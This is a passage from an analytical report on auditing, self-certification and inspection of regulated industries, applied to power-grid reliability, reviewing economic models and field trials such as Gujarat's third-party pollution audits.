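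A company that looks for its own violations can also create evidence that others may use against it. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) describes how the brewer Coors investigated its plant in Golden, Colorado, and found that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. State regulators, who would not otherwise have known, sought more than $1 million in fines based on the company's disclosure.

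The EPA tried to remove this disincentive in 1995. It agreed to waive the punitive part of a fine for companies that found a violation through systematic auditing, disclosed it promptly and corrected it, though it could still make them pay back any money they had saved by breaking the rule. Pfaff and colleagues found that, in the cases that followed, 91.5% of the self-reported violations concerned reporting and record-keeping, compared with 17% of those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The self-reported violations also appeared less serious, judging by the fines the EPA proposed before any discount.

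Companies may have reported mainly violations they could admit with little consequence, as the theory would predict. But the policy excluded violations that had caused or might cause serious harm, so the reported cases would look minor even if every company had been fully candid. Either way, a regulator that relied on these reports would have learned mostly about missing forms and little about emissions.

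In a later model by Peng Sun, described by ESMT Berlin (2018), the reward for disclosing an accidental release shrinks as time passes between inspections. The model concerns random events such as equipment failures, so it fits a broken relay better than a deliberate decision to skip maintenance.

Most of these models assume that a company tells the truth only when lying would leave it worse off. Heyes points to evidence that some firms report even when nothing forces them to, perhaps because of who runs them. A regulator who ignored this might inspect more than necessary and even make honest managers less cooperative.

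### What an honest report can cost the auditor

Hiring an auditor adds another party with its own interests. In the economist Jean Tirole's model of this problem, *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), an owner wants the truth, a worker knows it, and a supervisor sometimes finds evidence and can hide it in return for a bribe. For critical infrastructure, these are the regulator, the power company and the auditor. Tirole showed that the owner can do at least as well with a contract that makes bribery unprofitable as with one that tolerates it. But such a contract can be expensive, because the supervisor has to gain more from honesty than the worker would pay for silence.

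The bribe can be legal and unspoken, such as the prospect of future fees. Suppose a power company chooses its own auditor, who expects to earn $500,000 from it over the next few years. If a damning report carries a 30% risk of losing the client, honesty costs the auditor $150,000 in expected fees. The regulator back-checks one report in five. If a back-check always exposes a false report, the penalty must be at least $750,000, so that a one-in-five chance of paying it offsets the $150,000. If back-checks expose only 80% of false reports, the penalty must be at least $937,500. A small audit firm may not have that much money, although losing its license could hurt as much.

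A simpler remedy is for the regulator to assign auditors at random and pay them from a common fund. Auditors then can't lose a client by reporting honestly, so even a small penalty for false reports favors honesty. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2012) tested random assignment, central payment and back-checks together at industrial plants in India. The North American grid already has much of this protection, because power companies don't hire their auditors.

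Random assignment doesn't stop outright bribery. If the auditor finds the breach that carries a $1 million fine but files a false report, the company pays the fine only if a back-check exposes the report, which happens one time in five. The false report therefore saves the company $800,000 on average, and it could offer a bribe of up to that amount. The auditor's penalty would have to be $4 million to offset that bribe. If the regulator doubles the company's fine to $2 million, the largest bribe worth paying and the penalty needed to stop it also double.

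Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, showed that the harshest possible punishment of a manager isn't the best policy when the manager can bribe the auditor, which complicates Becker's advice to raise the fine and inspect less. In their model, internal auditors are free but may collude with the manager, while external auditors cost money but never collude. Random external audits have a role because they let an organization use its internal auditors without trusting them completely.

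Kofman and Lawarree assumed that external auditors never collude. Their result therefore shows how valuable honest outside auditors would be if a regulator could find them, but it isn't evidence that an outside firm is more honest than a company's own staff.

Regulators also have to carry out the audits they promise. When everyone seems to comply, a regulator may decide that audits waste money, and companies can anticipate this. Khalil and Lawarree (2006) studied the case in which nobody can commit to auditing in advance. They found that an auditor whose independence is easy to compromise may then be useless, and that even very stiff sanctions for fraud don't help. A fixed schedule, such as the three-year audit cycle for major grid operators, is one way to make the commitment credible.

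*Optimal Auditing in Hierarchical Relationships* (Kessler, 2004) distinguishes between an auditor who can hide evidence and one who can forge it. In the paper's model, the frequency of audits matters only if someone can forge the evidence. Otherwise, the regulator gains only from more accurate audits. Applied loosely to the grid, this result favors spending on tamper-resistant records and better instruments before doubling the number of audits.

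These models barely account for honest auditors who lack skill or time. They also leave out friendship, professional pride and the hope of a future job with the audited company. Some of those influences would remain no matter who paid the auditor.

### When two checkers miss the same fault

A second reviewer can catch faults that an honest and competent first reviewer misses. If each misses 10% of faults and their errors are independent, both will miss the same fault 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1).

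Reviewers who read the same logs, learned from the same manual and find the same things difficult will tend to miss the same faults. Statisticians measure this tendency with a correlation, which is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when both reviewers always miss the same ones. For two reviewers with the same miss rate *m* and a correlation *r*, the chance that both miss a fault is:

*m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

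With a miss rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both reviewers miss a fault is 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5%. The pair misses 55 faults in 1,000, compared with 10 if their errors were uncorrelated. Once the first reviewer has overlooked a fault, the second has a 55% chance of overlooking it too.

A weaker second reviewer can therefore be more useful than a stronger one if the weaker one checks different evidence. If the first reviewer misses 10% of faults and the second independently misses 30%, together they miss only 3%. On the grid, the second reviewer could be an inspector with a separate meter, working alongside an auditor who reads the plant's logs.

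People may also work less carefully when they know that someone else will check. Suppose two reviewers each start missing 20% of faults as a result. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, they would both miss 12% of faults, which is more than one careful reviewer would miss alone.

The arithmetic depends on a correlation that a regulator usually can't measure, because nobody has counted the faults that both reviewers missed. It also counts a fault as fixed once either reviewer finds it. In practice, a manager has to believe the reviewer who reported the fault and pay for the repair.

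### The limit on testing

In principle, an outsider could test the equipment instead of relying on these arguments. Using a system many times could establish that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses.

An outside tester could show with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, but would need about 3,000 trials without a single failure. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at just under 3,000 trials. If one trial fails, the tester needs roughly 4,700 trials in total.

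A relay test on a workbench takes minutes, so running 3,000 of them may be feasible. But if the regulator wants to know how a whole power station behaves in real disturbances, and ten suitable disturbances occur each year, observing 3,000 would take 300 years.

US guidance on airliner design sets a far stricter target of less than about one catastrophic failure of a system per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by testing would take about 3 billion hours without a catastrophic failure, or more than 340 years with a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

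Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the trials resemble real use, that one trial does not affect the next, and that the system stays the same throughout. A software update may make the earlier trials irrelevant. For very rare failures, a regulator therefore has to rely on something other than a count of successful tests, such as an analysis of the design, and the people who know most about the design usually work for the manufacturer.

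### Relying on the maker, or checking the paperwork

In *Trust and Technology* (2010), the sociologist John Downer used this difficulty to explain why the US Federal Aviation Administration lets manufacturers' employees, including engineers at Boeing, do much of the work of certifying new aircraft. He argued that the problem is more fundamental than a lack of money or the agency's closeness to the industry, which are the common explanations, and that a larger budget wouldn't remove it.

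No test reproduces every condition an aircraft will meet in service, so someone has to judge whether a test is realistic enough and whether an odd result matters. That judgment depends on experience that engineers gain by designing and building the aircraft and can't fully write down. A regulator would practically have to join the design team to learn the same things. Regulators therefore end up assessing whether the engineers are competent and honest enough to trust, instead of assessing the technology.

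Downer's argument is a serious problem for anyone who thinks a safety regulator can simply replace a company's experts with its own. But it explains why regulators rely on manufacturers, not why the public should feel safe when they do. The engineer who knows an aircraft best may also have a deadline and a boss who wants it certified. Tirole's supervisor could at least be a different person from the worker, but under delegation the two may work side by side at the same company.

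In *Rational Accidents* (2024), Downer argued that airliners are so reliable because manufacturers change their designs slowly and learn from an enormous number of flights, including the ones that crash. This approach offers little help with a technology that is new, changes quickly or can't be allowed a few disasters.

*The Audit Society* (1997), by the accounting professor Michael Power, describes how auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors often couldn't judge the medical care or teaching directly, so they checked whether the organization had a system for controlling its quality. Organizations responded by producing the records that auditors wanted to see. Power called the result a ritual of verification, because it reassured people without necessarily showing whether the work was good. When an audit failed to prevent a scandal,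 the usual response was to demand more auditing, partly because nobody had agreed on what the audit should have achieved.

An audit of a power plant could become a ritual if the auditor read the procedure for restarting generators, saw a signature on every checklist and passed the plant while its automatic voltage regulator was off. But checking paperwork can also improve safety. Hattery's cases involved vague restart checklists, and an auditor who insisted on a better one might well have prevented some of them. Power relied on institutional history and interpretation, not a comparison of accident rates, so he can't tell us how often auditing becomes a ritual or how much safety it adds when it doesn't.

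Downer and Power agree that an outsider can't directly judge complex work. In Downer's account, the regulator judges the experts instead, and Power would ask how. Checking their qualifications, procedures and signatures creates another audit of paperwork, while relying on long acquaintance may make the regulator too friendly with the experts to notice when they are wrong.

The strength of Downer's case for relying on designers depends on what is being checked. Comparing a solar inverter's voltage limit with the rule doesn't require the manufacturer's intuition. The case is far stronger for judging whether a new flight-control system will behave safely in a situation nobody has tested, because that requires much more of the designers' knowledge.

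## Randomized experiments on audits and inspections

In a trial in Gujarat, India, economists tested whether factory auditors report more truthfully when the factories no longer choose and pay them. The trial didn't compare outside audits with self-certification, because the rules already required every factory in it to hire an outside auditor.

### How Gujarat's audits worked

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants. In 1996, the state's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an annual audit, because inspections did not seem to be enforcing the pollution limits. Each plant chose and paid its own audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and reported to both the plant and the regulator.

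As safeguards, the court required auditors to have relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could also decertify anyone who filed inaccurate reports. But auditors' income still depended on pleasing the plants. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, concluded that many auditors weren't taking all the required measurements.

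Nobody involved seemed to trust the audit reports. The regulator gave them little more than a formal review, and factory owners went to court, unsuccessfully, to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator didn't follow up on them.

### The reform

The trial covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a new system in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of the 233 and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks, to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings for the same pollutants at the same places.

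In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system, where the auditors didn't expect anyone to check their work. This let the researchers compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

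### Readings just below the limit

The clearest sign of false reporting came from readings of suspended particulate matter, the fine solids and droplets in boiler smoke. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. The table shows how many readings fell just below it, between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| Plants | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Back-check readings just below the limit |
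|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, 59% of the back-check readings were above the limit, compared with 7% of the auditors' readings, which clustered below it. Accurate readings could also cluster there if plants spent just enough on pollution control to pass, or if a friendly regulator had set the limit at a level most plants already met. In either case, the back-check readings should have shown the same clustering.

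The back-checks also found more plants with very low pollution than the auditors had reported. An auditor who had taken no measurement could write down a number slightly below the limit, which would pass without attracting attention. This was cheaper than documenting a very low reading, so even some clean plants got inaccurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that about 85% of readings across all pollutants met the legal standard, but about 56% of back-check readings did. The gap of 29 percentage points is the rate of false compliance. Under the new system, that rate fell by 23 points, or about 80%.

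Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. They found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new system. Better audit firms therefore can't easily explain this improvement.

Auditors' reports came much closer to the back-checks under the new system, even though plants under both systems knew when the auditor was coming. Advance notice may still explain part of the gap under the old system, because plants could run their filters on the day of the audit, and an honest auditor might then record less pollution than a surprise back-check a week later.

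A more serious gap is that about 30% of the plants submitted no audit in a given year, and the worst polluters may have been among them. Random assignment and central payment can make auditors more honest, but they don't help when a plant isn't audited, and the new system didn't noticeably change how many plants submitted audits.

### What happened to pollution

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Many of these plants were also receiving extra inspections in a second trial, so the researchers compared only those that were not. *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) lists 116 such plants under the new audit system and 120 under the old one, before subtracting those that had closed or couldn't be surveyed.

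Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Using standard deviations lets researchers average pollutants with very different scales. The 95% confidence interval runs from almost no reduction to about 0.4. Part of the result comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the highest 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argued against the cap because those plants had records of violations and other measurements also showed heavy pollution there.

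Most of the improvement was in water pollution. The share of readings that met the legal standard rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

Pollution could fall with little change in compliance because many plants were far above the limits. Biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of water pollution, is the amount of oxygen that microbes use as they break down waste. At plants whose wastewater received no further treatment, it averaged 191 milligrams per liter, and the limit was 30. A drop of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per liter, which would leave the average plant at almost five times the limit.

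The reductions seem to have come from roughly the dirtiest fifth of readings. The regulator's penalties may explain this. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its power and water in under 10% of cases where the plant was less than 50% over a limit, but in over 70% of cases where the plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold. Accurate audits therefore gave the worst polluters much more to fear but changed little for other plants.

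The researchers estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, mainly from lower pollution. They called these estimates far from definitive because the calculations rest on strong assumptions about the damage from pollution and omit part of the cost of reducing it. The trial also lasted only two years, and the people doing the back-checks might eventually collude with auditors.

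### Which change did the work

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the trial can't show which of them mattered most. The 473 plants were too few to test each change separately.

The researchers found some evidence about accuracy pay, which began a year after the rest of the new system. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling from season to season, but it rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. Reported pollution at the other plants stayed roughly flat. But the researchers didn't choose at random which auditors would get accuracy pay, and other things changed around the same time. The researchers reassigned auditors at the start of each year and used the first year's readings to show each auditor how the accuracy scoring would work. Some auditors may have improved because they had seen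 their scores.

There is also tentative evidence that back-checks improved reporting on their own. At plants under the old system, auditors reported more accurately if one of their clients had recently been back-checked, perhaps because they realized it could happen again.

Higher fees alone probably wouldn't have achieved much. An audit paid about 21,000 rupees more under the new system than under the old one, but the researchers estimated that doing the work properly cost an extra 26,000. An auditor who didn't expect to be checked could have kept the money and continued to invent readings.

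*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report to the trial's funder, recommended that the Gujarat regulator adopt random assignment, back-checks and a fixed payment structure. Adopting only one of these measures would be risky. Random assignment without back-checks would leave room for bribes, and if plants could still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would attract clients despite the back-checks.

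### Village roads in Indonesia

In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), the economist Benjamin Olken describes an experiment in just over 600 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money. Normally, a village had about a 4% chance of an audit by the central government's audit agency. Before construction began, officials told a random group of villages that they would certainly be audited and that the auditors would present their findings at a public meeting.

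Olken measured the result independently of the auditors. He sent engineers to dig samples from the finished roads and estimate how much rock, sand and gravel the builders had used. His team also surveyed local prices and wages and built short test roads to learn how much material is normally lost during construction. A village's missing expenditure was the difference between what it claimed to have spent and what its road should have cost.

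In villages with the usual chance of an audit, more than a quarter of the money was missing. Making an audit certain reduced this share by about 8 percentage points, a large effect, but close to a fifth of the money still disappeared. Auditors often found procedural faults, such as poor paperwork, but these were seldom proof of theft. Audited projects also hired more relatives of the people in charge, so some officials may have switched to favoritism that auditors were less likely to punish.

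Olken also tested monitoring by the villagers. In some villages, his team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and in some of these it added anonymous comment forms. On average, these measures had little effect on the total amount missing. The invitations reduced missing wages but not missing materials. Workers could easily tell whether they had been paid, but villagers could not easily tell whether the gravel under a road was as deep as recorded in the accounts.

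### Tax returns in Denmark

The Danish tax system allows a more direct comparison of people's own declarations with outside information. For *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Henrik Kleven and colleagues worked with the Danish authorities to study more than 40,000 taxpayers. Tax officers thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the others.

Employers and banks report much of Danish income directly to the government. Tax economists call this "third-party reporting", although an employer reporting wages is not an auditor. The audits found almost no evasion on this income. People had concealed around 40% of the income that no one else reported, such as many self-employment earnings.

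The researchers randomized who was audited, but not who earned which kind of income. Self-employed people may differ from employees in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure exactly what would happen if the government began to receive outside reports on self-employed people's earnings. The evidence about audits is stronger because they were randomized. People who were audited declared more self-reported income the next year, and so did people who received a letter warning that an audit was likely. Neither audits nor letters changed how much people declared of the income that others had already reported to the government.

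This suggests an alternative to sending more auditors to power plants. A company will find it harder to misstate its voltage if the transmission operator has its own reading from the same place. But the second reading has to come from a source the company doesn't control, just as Danish employees didn't control what their employers reported.

### Random inspections in California and Gujarat

California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in hazardous industries for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. The inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. This is the only one of these experiments that measured physical harm to people,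 and its data came from workers' compensation claims instead of the inspectors' violation counts.

The second Gujarat trial had a weaker result. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues raised the average number of inspections at a random half of 960 plants from about two a year to four. Two-person teams of recently retired staff from the regulator made the extra visits. The officials who decided on penalties didn't know which plants were assigned extra inspections.

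The extra inspections led to more citations and threats of closure, but plants only slightly increased their compliance. In the preliminary results that Duflo and colleagues gave their funder, pollution fell by about 0.1 standard deviations, which they couldn't distinguish from no change.

At that stage, they thought that inspections had little effect because punishment came only after several steps. One plant's file in Duflo and colleagues' supplement shows how slow the process could be. Inspectors visited in September 2008, and the regulator ordered the plant to close the following January. The plant installed new equipment, but in May, after two more inspections, the regulator again ordered it to close. The plant then changed its production process, and the regulator lifted the order in June, more than nine months after the first visit.

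In the published paper, the researchers emphasized a different explanation, that the regulator already knew roughly where to look. When it chose its own targets, half the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest could receive ten. The extra random visits found fewer extreme violators. The researchers estimated that inspections at plants the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number at randomly chosen plants would have. That figure comes from simulations with an economic model fitted to the trial's data, so it is less direct evidence than the small effect of the extra visits.

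The explanations are compatible, since inspecting a moderately dirty plant does little if the regulator rarely punishes moderate violations. They may also help explain why inspections had a larger effect in California. A randomly chosen workplace there might otherwise have gone years without an inspection, while inspectors already visited the dirtiest plants in Gujarat often. Fixing many workplace hazards also costs less than installing a new wastewater system.

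The second Gujarat trial gives some support to NERC's practice of concentrating on companies that pose more risk. But Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator's information about pollution was poor and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. A regulator that visits only the plants it suspects can't learn much about the others. A small number of random inspections can be worthwhile even if they correct few violations, because the regulator learns from them how often its suspicions are wrong.

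### What carries over to infrastructure

All of these experiments measured things that happen often. Major blackouts are so rare that a similar trial on a power grid would probably fail to detect even a large benefit.

Suppose each of 500 power plants has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a major outage in a given year, and independent audits would halve that chance. If researchers randomly assigned audits to 250 of the plants and tracked all 500 for two years, they should expect 0.5 outages among the unaudited plants and 0.25 among the audited ones. They would have a nearly even chance of seeing none at all. For an 80% chance of detecting the benefit, they would need about 70 outages, which would take about 180 years.

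A trial could count the faults that make outages more likely, such as wrong inverter settings or automatic voltage regulators left switched off. Engineers could assign independent checks to a random half of solar plants, then make surprise visits to both halves a year later and compare the settings. This would show whether the checks corrected the settings, but engineers would have to estimate separately how much each correction reduced the risk of a blackout.

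The evidence on auditors' incentives should transfer better, because a grid auditor who depended on a plant for future work would face much the same temptation as one in Gujarat. North American grid auditors don't face it, because the companies they audit don't hire them. NERC reviews their audits, but reviewing an audit file is different from taking an unannounced second reading at the plant.

Gujarat's regulator could also cut off a factory's electricity, and the factories that cleaned up were mostly those with reason to fear that penalty. Conventional generators in Spain faced no such penalty for breaking the rule on reactive output. Before the 2025 blackout, an honest auditor could have told the grid operator which generators it couldn't rely on, and the operator could have planned around them. But the Gujarat results give little reason to expect that an audit would have changed how the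 generators behaved.

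## Statistical studies of regimes in operation

Researchers judge a safety regime in operation by comparing an industry before and after a rule change, or companies that joined a program with companies that did not. Both comparisons can mislead, because other things usually change at the same time as the rule, and companies choose whether to join the program.

### Trees and power lines since 2007

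Overgrown trees helped cause the 2003 blackout, and outages from trees are one of the few kinds of grid failure that NERC counted both before and after its standards became mandatory. A loaded line heats up and sags. If a tree has grown too close, current can jump to it and the line shuts off, which NERC calls a "grow-in". The first mandatory standard on vegetation took effect on June 18, 2007, according to Reisinger (2025), in *Enforcement Explained*, a column by a lawyer at ReliabilityFirst. NERC's *Vegetation-Related Transmission Outage Report Third Quarter 2009* (2009) gives these counts of grow-in outages on lines of 230 kilovolts (kV) or more:

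| Year | 230 kV | 345 kV | 500 and 765 kV | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| 2005 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 15 |
| 2006 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| 2007 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 15 |
| 2008 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| 2009, to September | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The standard had no visible effect at first. NERC's *Third Quarter 2008 Vegetation-Related Transmission Outages* (2008) lists 11 grow-ins for July to September 2007, just after the standard took effect, and 5 for the same months of 2008. There were none in those months of 2009. A delay is plausible because clearing thousands of miles of line takes time, but the counts are small, and only 2009 looks clearly better than the years before the standard.

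Grow-ins on large lines have probably become rarer since then. NERC and the regions settled eight violations of the main clearance requirement between January 2020 and August 2025, by Reisinger's count. This figure covers settled cases rather than outages, so it doesn't continue the earlier series.

Even a clear fall wouldn't show that auditing caused it. Companies became subject to binding rules, fines and compulsory audits in the same month, June 2007, and no similar companies stayed outside the system for comparison. FERC's *Revisions to Reliability Standard for Transmission Vegetation Management* (2013) later approved a stricter version of the rules, which for the first time required owners to inspect every covered line annually and finish all the work in their yearly plans. Meanwhile, utilities gained better cameras and LiDAR, which uses lasers to measure the distance between branches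 and wires. Some utilities might have cut more trees after 2003 even if Congress had done nothing.

The new rules also gave owners a reason to describe outages differently. A grow-in, in which a tree grows into a line, violates the standard, but a tree that falls on the line from outside the owner's corridor does not. An owner can't easily hide the outage of a major line because neighboring operators will notice it, but it is usually the owner who reports the cause. NERC's *Vegetation-related Transmission Outage Reporting* (2008) encouraged owners to report their own grow-ins within 48 hours.

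Lines below 200 kV could serve as a comparison group, since the standard generally applies from 200 kV upward. ReliabilityFirst's *Vegetation Management* reports that most vegetation outages in its region occur on lines of 100 to 199 kV. If outages fell faster on the covered lines, weather and better surveying tools would be less likely explanations, because they affect both groups. But owners may have maintained their largest lines better even without the standard, and the comparison could not separate the effect of audits from the effects of binding rules and fines.

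### Protection systems that misoperate

A protection system misoperates when it disconnects healthy equipment or fails to disconnect faulty equipment. According to a NERC filing summarized by FERC, misoperations contribute to nearly all major system failures unrelated to severe weather. Regulators track misoperations as a percentage of all protection system operations, as ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) explains.

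NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) records 1,170 misoperations among 18,296 operations in 2020 (6.4%) and 1,085 among 19,370 in 2024 (5.6%). NERC found that the 2024 rate was significantly lower than in the previous four years and took this as evidence that its work with the industry is effective. But standards were mandatory in all five years, so the improvement does not show the effect of making them mandatory in 2007. NERC proposed its present system for collecting these data only in 2014, along with a revised standard.

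The misoperation rate can also rise for reasons unrelated to maintenance. In the Northeast, it rose from 8.3% in 2023 to 12.3% in 2024. Misoperations increased from 145 to 191, but total operations also fell from 1,752 to 1,559, possibly because of milder conditions or better tree clearing. If total operations had stayed at 1,752, the 2024 rate would have been 10.9%. NERC also attributed the rise to flooding, repeated failures of equipment awaiting repair, and a change in how one company reports.

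Wrong settings and relay failures are the most common causes of misoperations. An auditor might catch a wrong setting, but so might a better-trained engineer, and a new relay can fix a relay failure without an audit. NERC (2016) described workshops, webinars and root-cause studies that it ran alongside enforcement, and any of these could have reduced misoperations.

Performance can also worsen while the rules stay in force. Conventional generators had a forced outage rate of 9.2% in 2025, compared with a historical norm of 7 to 8%, according to the American Public Power Association's (2026) summary of NERC's latest report. Coal and gas plants caused most of the increase, and Utility Dive (2026) notes that most large coal units are more than 40 years old. Aging equipment can therefore hide a benefit from auditing, and new equipment can make auditing look more effective than it is.

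### Responsible Care

The chemical industry offers a better comparison, because some companies joined its safety program and others didn't. The industry's main American trade association created the program, Responsible Care, in 1989, after the disaster at Bhopal, India, and other accidents had damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets. Each year they assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. This was self-certification with almost no penalty for failure, since the association had never expelled a member for poor compliance.

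King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They took the toxic emissions that plants must report to the EPA, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant's total with the amount expected for its size and branch of the industry.

Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to join the program. Members improved more slowly than non-members, by about a ninth of a standard deviation a year. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, this difference was no longer statistically significant. That method removes lasting differences between companies, but its estimate of the program's effect comes only from the few companies that joined or left during the study.

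King and Lenox compared the industry before and after 1990. The yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than 2 among members. This difference remained when they compared each company with itself. They suggested that the program might have directed public pressure at the companies outside it. In their account, membership can act as a smoke screen, because outsiders can't tell a company that follows the code from one that only signed it.

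The main confounder is that members differed from non-members to begin with. They may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier in 1990. If so, they had less real pollution to remove, and their slower improvement might not mean less effort. King and Lenox were more confident that the program hadn't helped than that it had done harm.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, reached a much more favorable result. They studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. To account for differences between members and non-members, they used the regulatory pressure companies faced over pollution. This pressure made companies more likely to join, and they assumed it didn't affect accidents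 in any other way. If a company under pressure over its emissions also repaired its valves and retrained its operators, the estimate would wrongly include some of that improvement as an effect of the program.

The same two economists estimated in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013) that plants owned by Responsible Care members released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants owned by non-members. So different researchers or methods don't fully explain why the two accounts of the program differ.

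Both effects could be real. An explosion destroys the company's own plant, stops production and makes the news, so managers have a strong reason to apply what other members teach them about preventing one. They have less reason to do so for routine emissions, which mostly harm the neighbors. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, noted that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, which lets one company benefit from the efforts of others.

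The association later added outside checks. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry answered King and Lenox's criticism by pointing to a new management system and a compulsory security program with third-party verification. Basta, in the trade magazine *Chemical Processing*, called the program's development remarkable and cited its mandatory compliance and auditing.

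King came to favor third-party checks, writing in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that more successful programs often use them to verify compliance. He adds that effective programs also discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation. Comparing programs therefore can't show how much the outside checks contribute. Comparing members with non-members before and after certification began would be more informative, especially if it covered both emissions and accidents.

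### When companies keep a promise to police themselves

In 1995 the EPA adopted a policy of waiving punitive fines for companies that disclosed their own violations, which gave researchers another way to test self-regulation. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied which companies used the policy and what they did afterward.

In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel found that plants were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently been inspected or faced other enforcement. The economic models of self-reporting predict this. Some of these "voluntary" disclosures therefore depended on government inspectors.

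Companies that used the policy also promised to monitor themselves in future. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel used 1993–2003 data on plants subject to the federal Clean Air Act to see which companies kept that promise. Companies were more likely to keep it if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. Companies were less likely to keep it if they had a poor compliance record or had made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment.

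The results about threats and surveillance need not conflict. A company that is inspected often knows that regulators will notice a broken promise, while one that signs to escape a particular penalty may lose interest once the danger has passed. Another possible explanation is that regulators threatened the companies they already considered least reliable. Short and Toffel could account for a plant's recorded history, but not for everything an inspector knew about its managers.

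*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that regulators shifted attention away from companies that disclosed violations. Fewer inspections alone could make these companies look more compliant. But the study found that their environmental performance improved as well as their compliance, so fewer inspections are unlikely to explain the whole result. The companies that disclosed violations may already have intended to improve.

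The studies give some support to NERC's policy of letting only proven companies self-log, but much less to using self-policing to reform companies with bad records.

### Vehicle test stations that compete for customers

Emissions testing in New York State shows how independent checkers can fail when customers choose them. Private garages test the cars, and the state limits what they can charge. A garage therefore can't attract many customers by cutting its price, but it can attract them by passing cars that should fail.

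Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues analyzed about 28 million tests at more than 11,000 of these garages in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013). Garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed, which helps explain the leniency. The main confounder is that garages don't choose their locations at random. Drivers in areas with many garages may maintain their cars better, and the records include a car's age and model but not its full condition.

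*Ethical Spillovers in Firms* (2008), an earlier study by Pierce and Jason Snyder, followed inspectors who worked at more than one garage and found that they adapted to the leniency of each workplace almost immediately. This makes it harder to attribute leniency to a few dishonest inspectors. Gujarat's audit firms likewise adapted to who hired them.

This evidence concerns competition between outside inspectors. It suggests that adding more private auditors could make them more lenient if companies can choose who audits them. It does not show that garages pass more cars than drivers would if they tested their own.

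### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official laboratory tests. The software kept emissions of nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and contribute to smog, within the legal limit during a test but let them rise on the road. The cars passed under two different systems. In the United States, manufacturers did most of the testing themselves and the EPA repeated some of it. In Europe, national authorities relied on outside testing organizations known as technical services.

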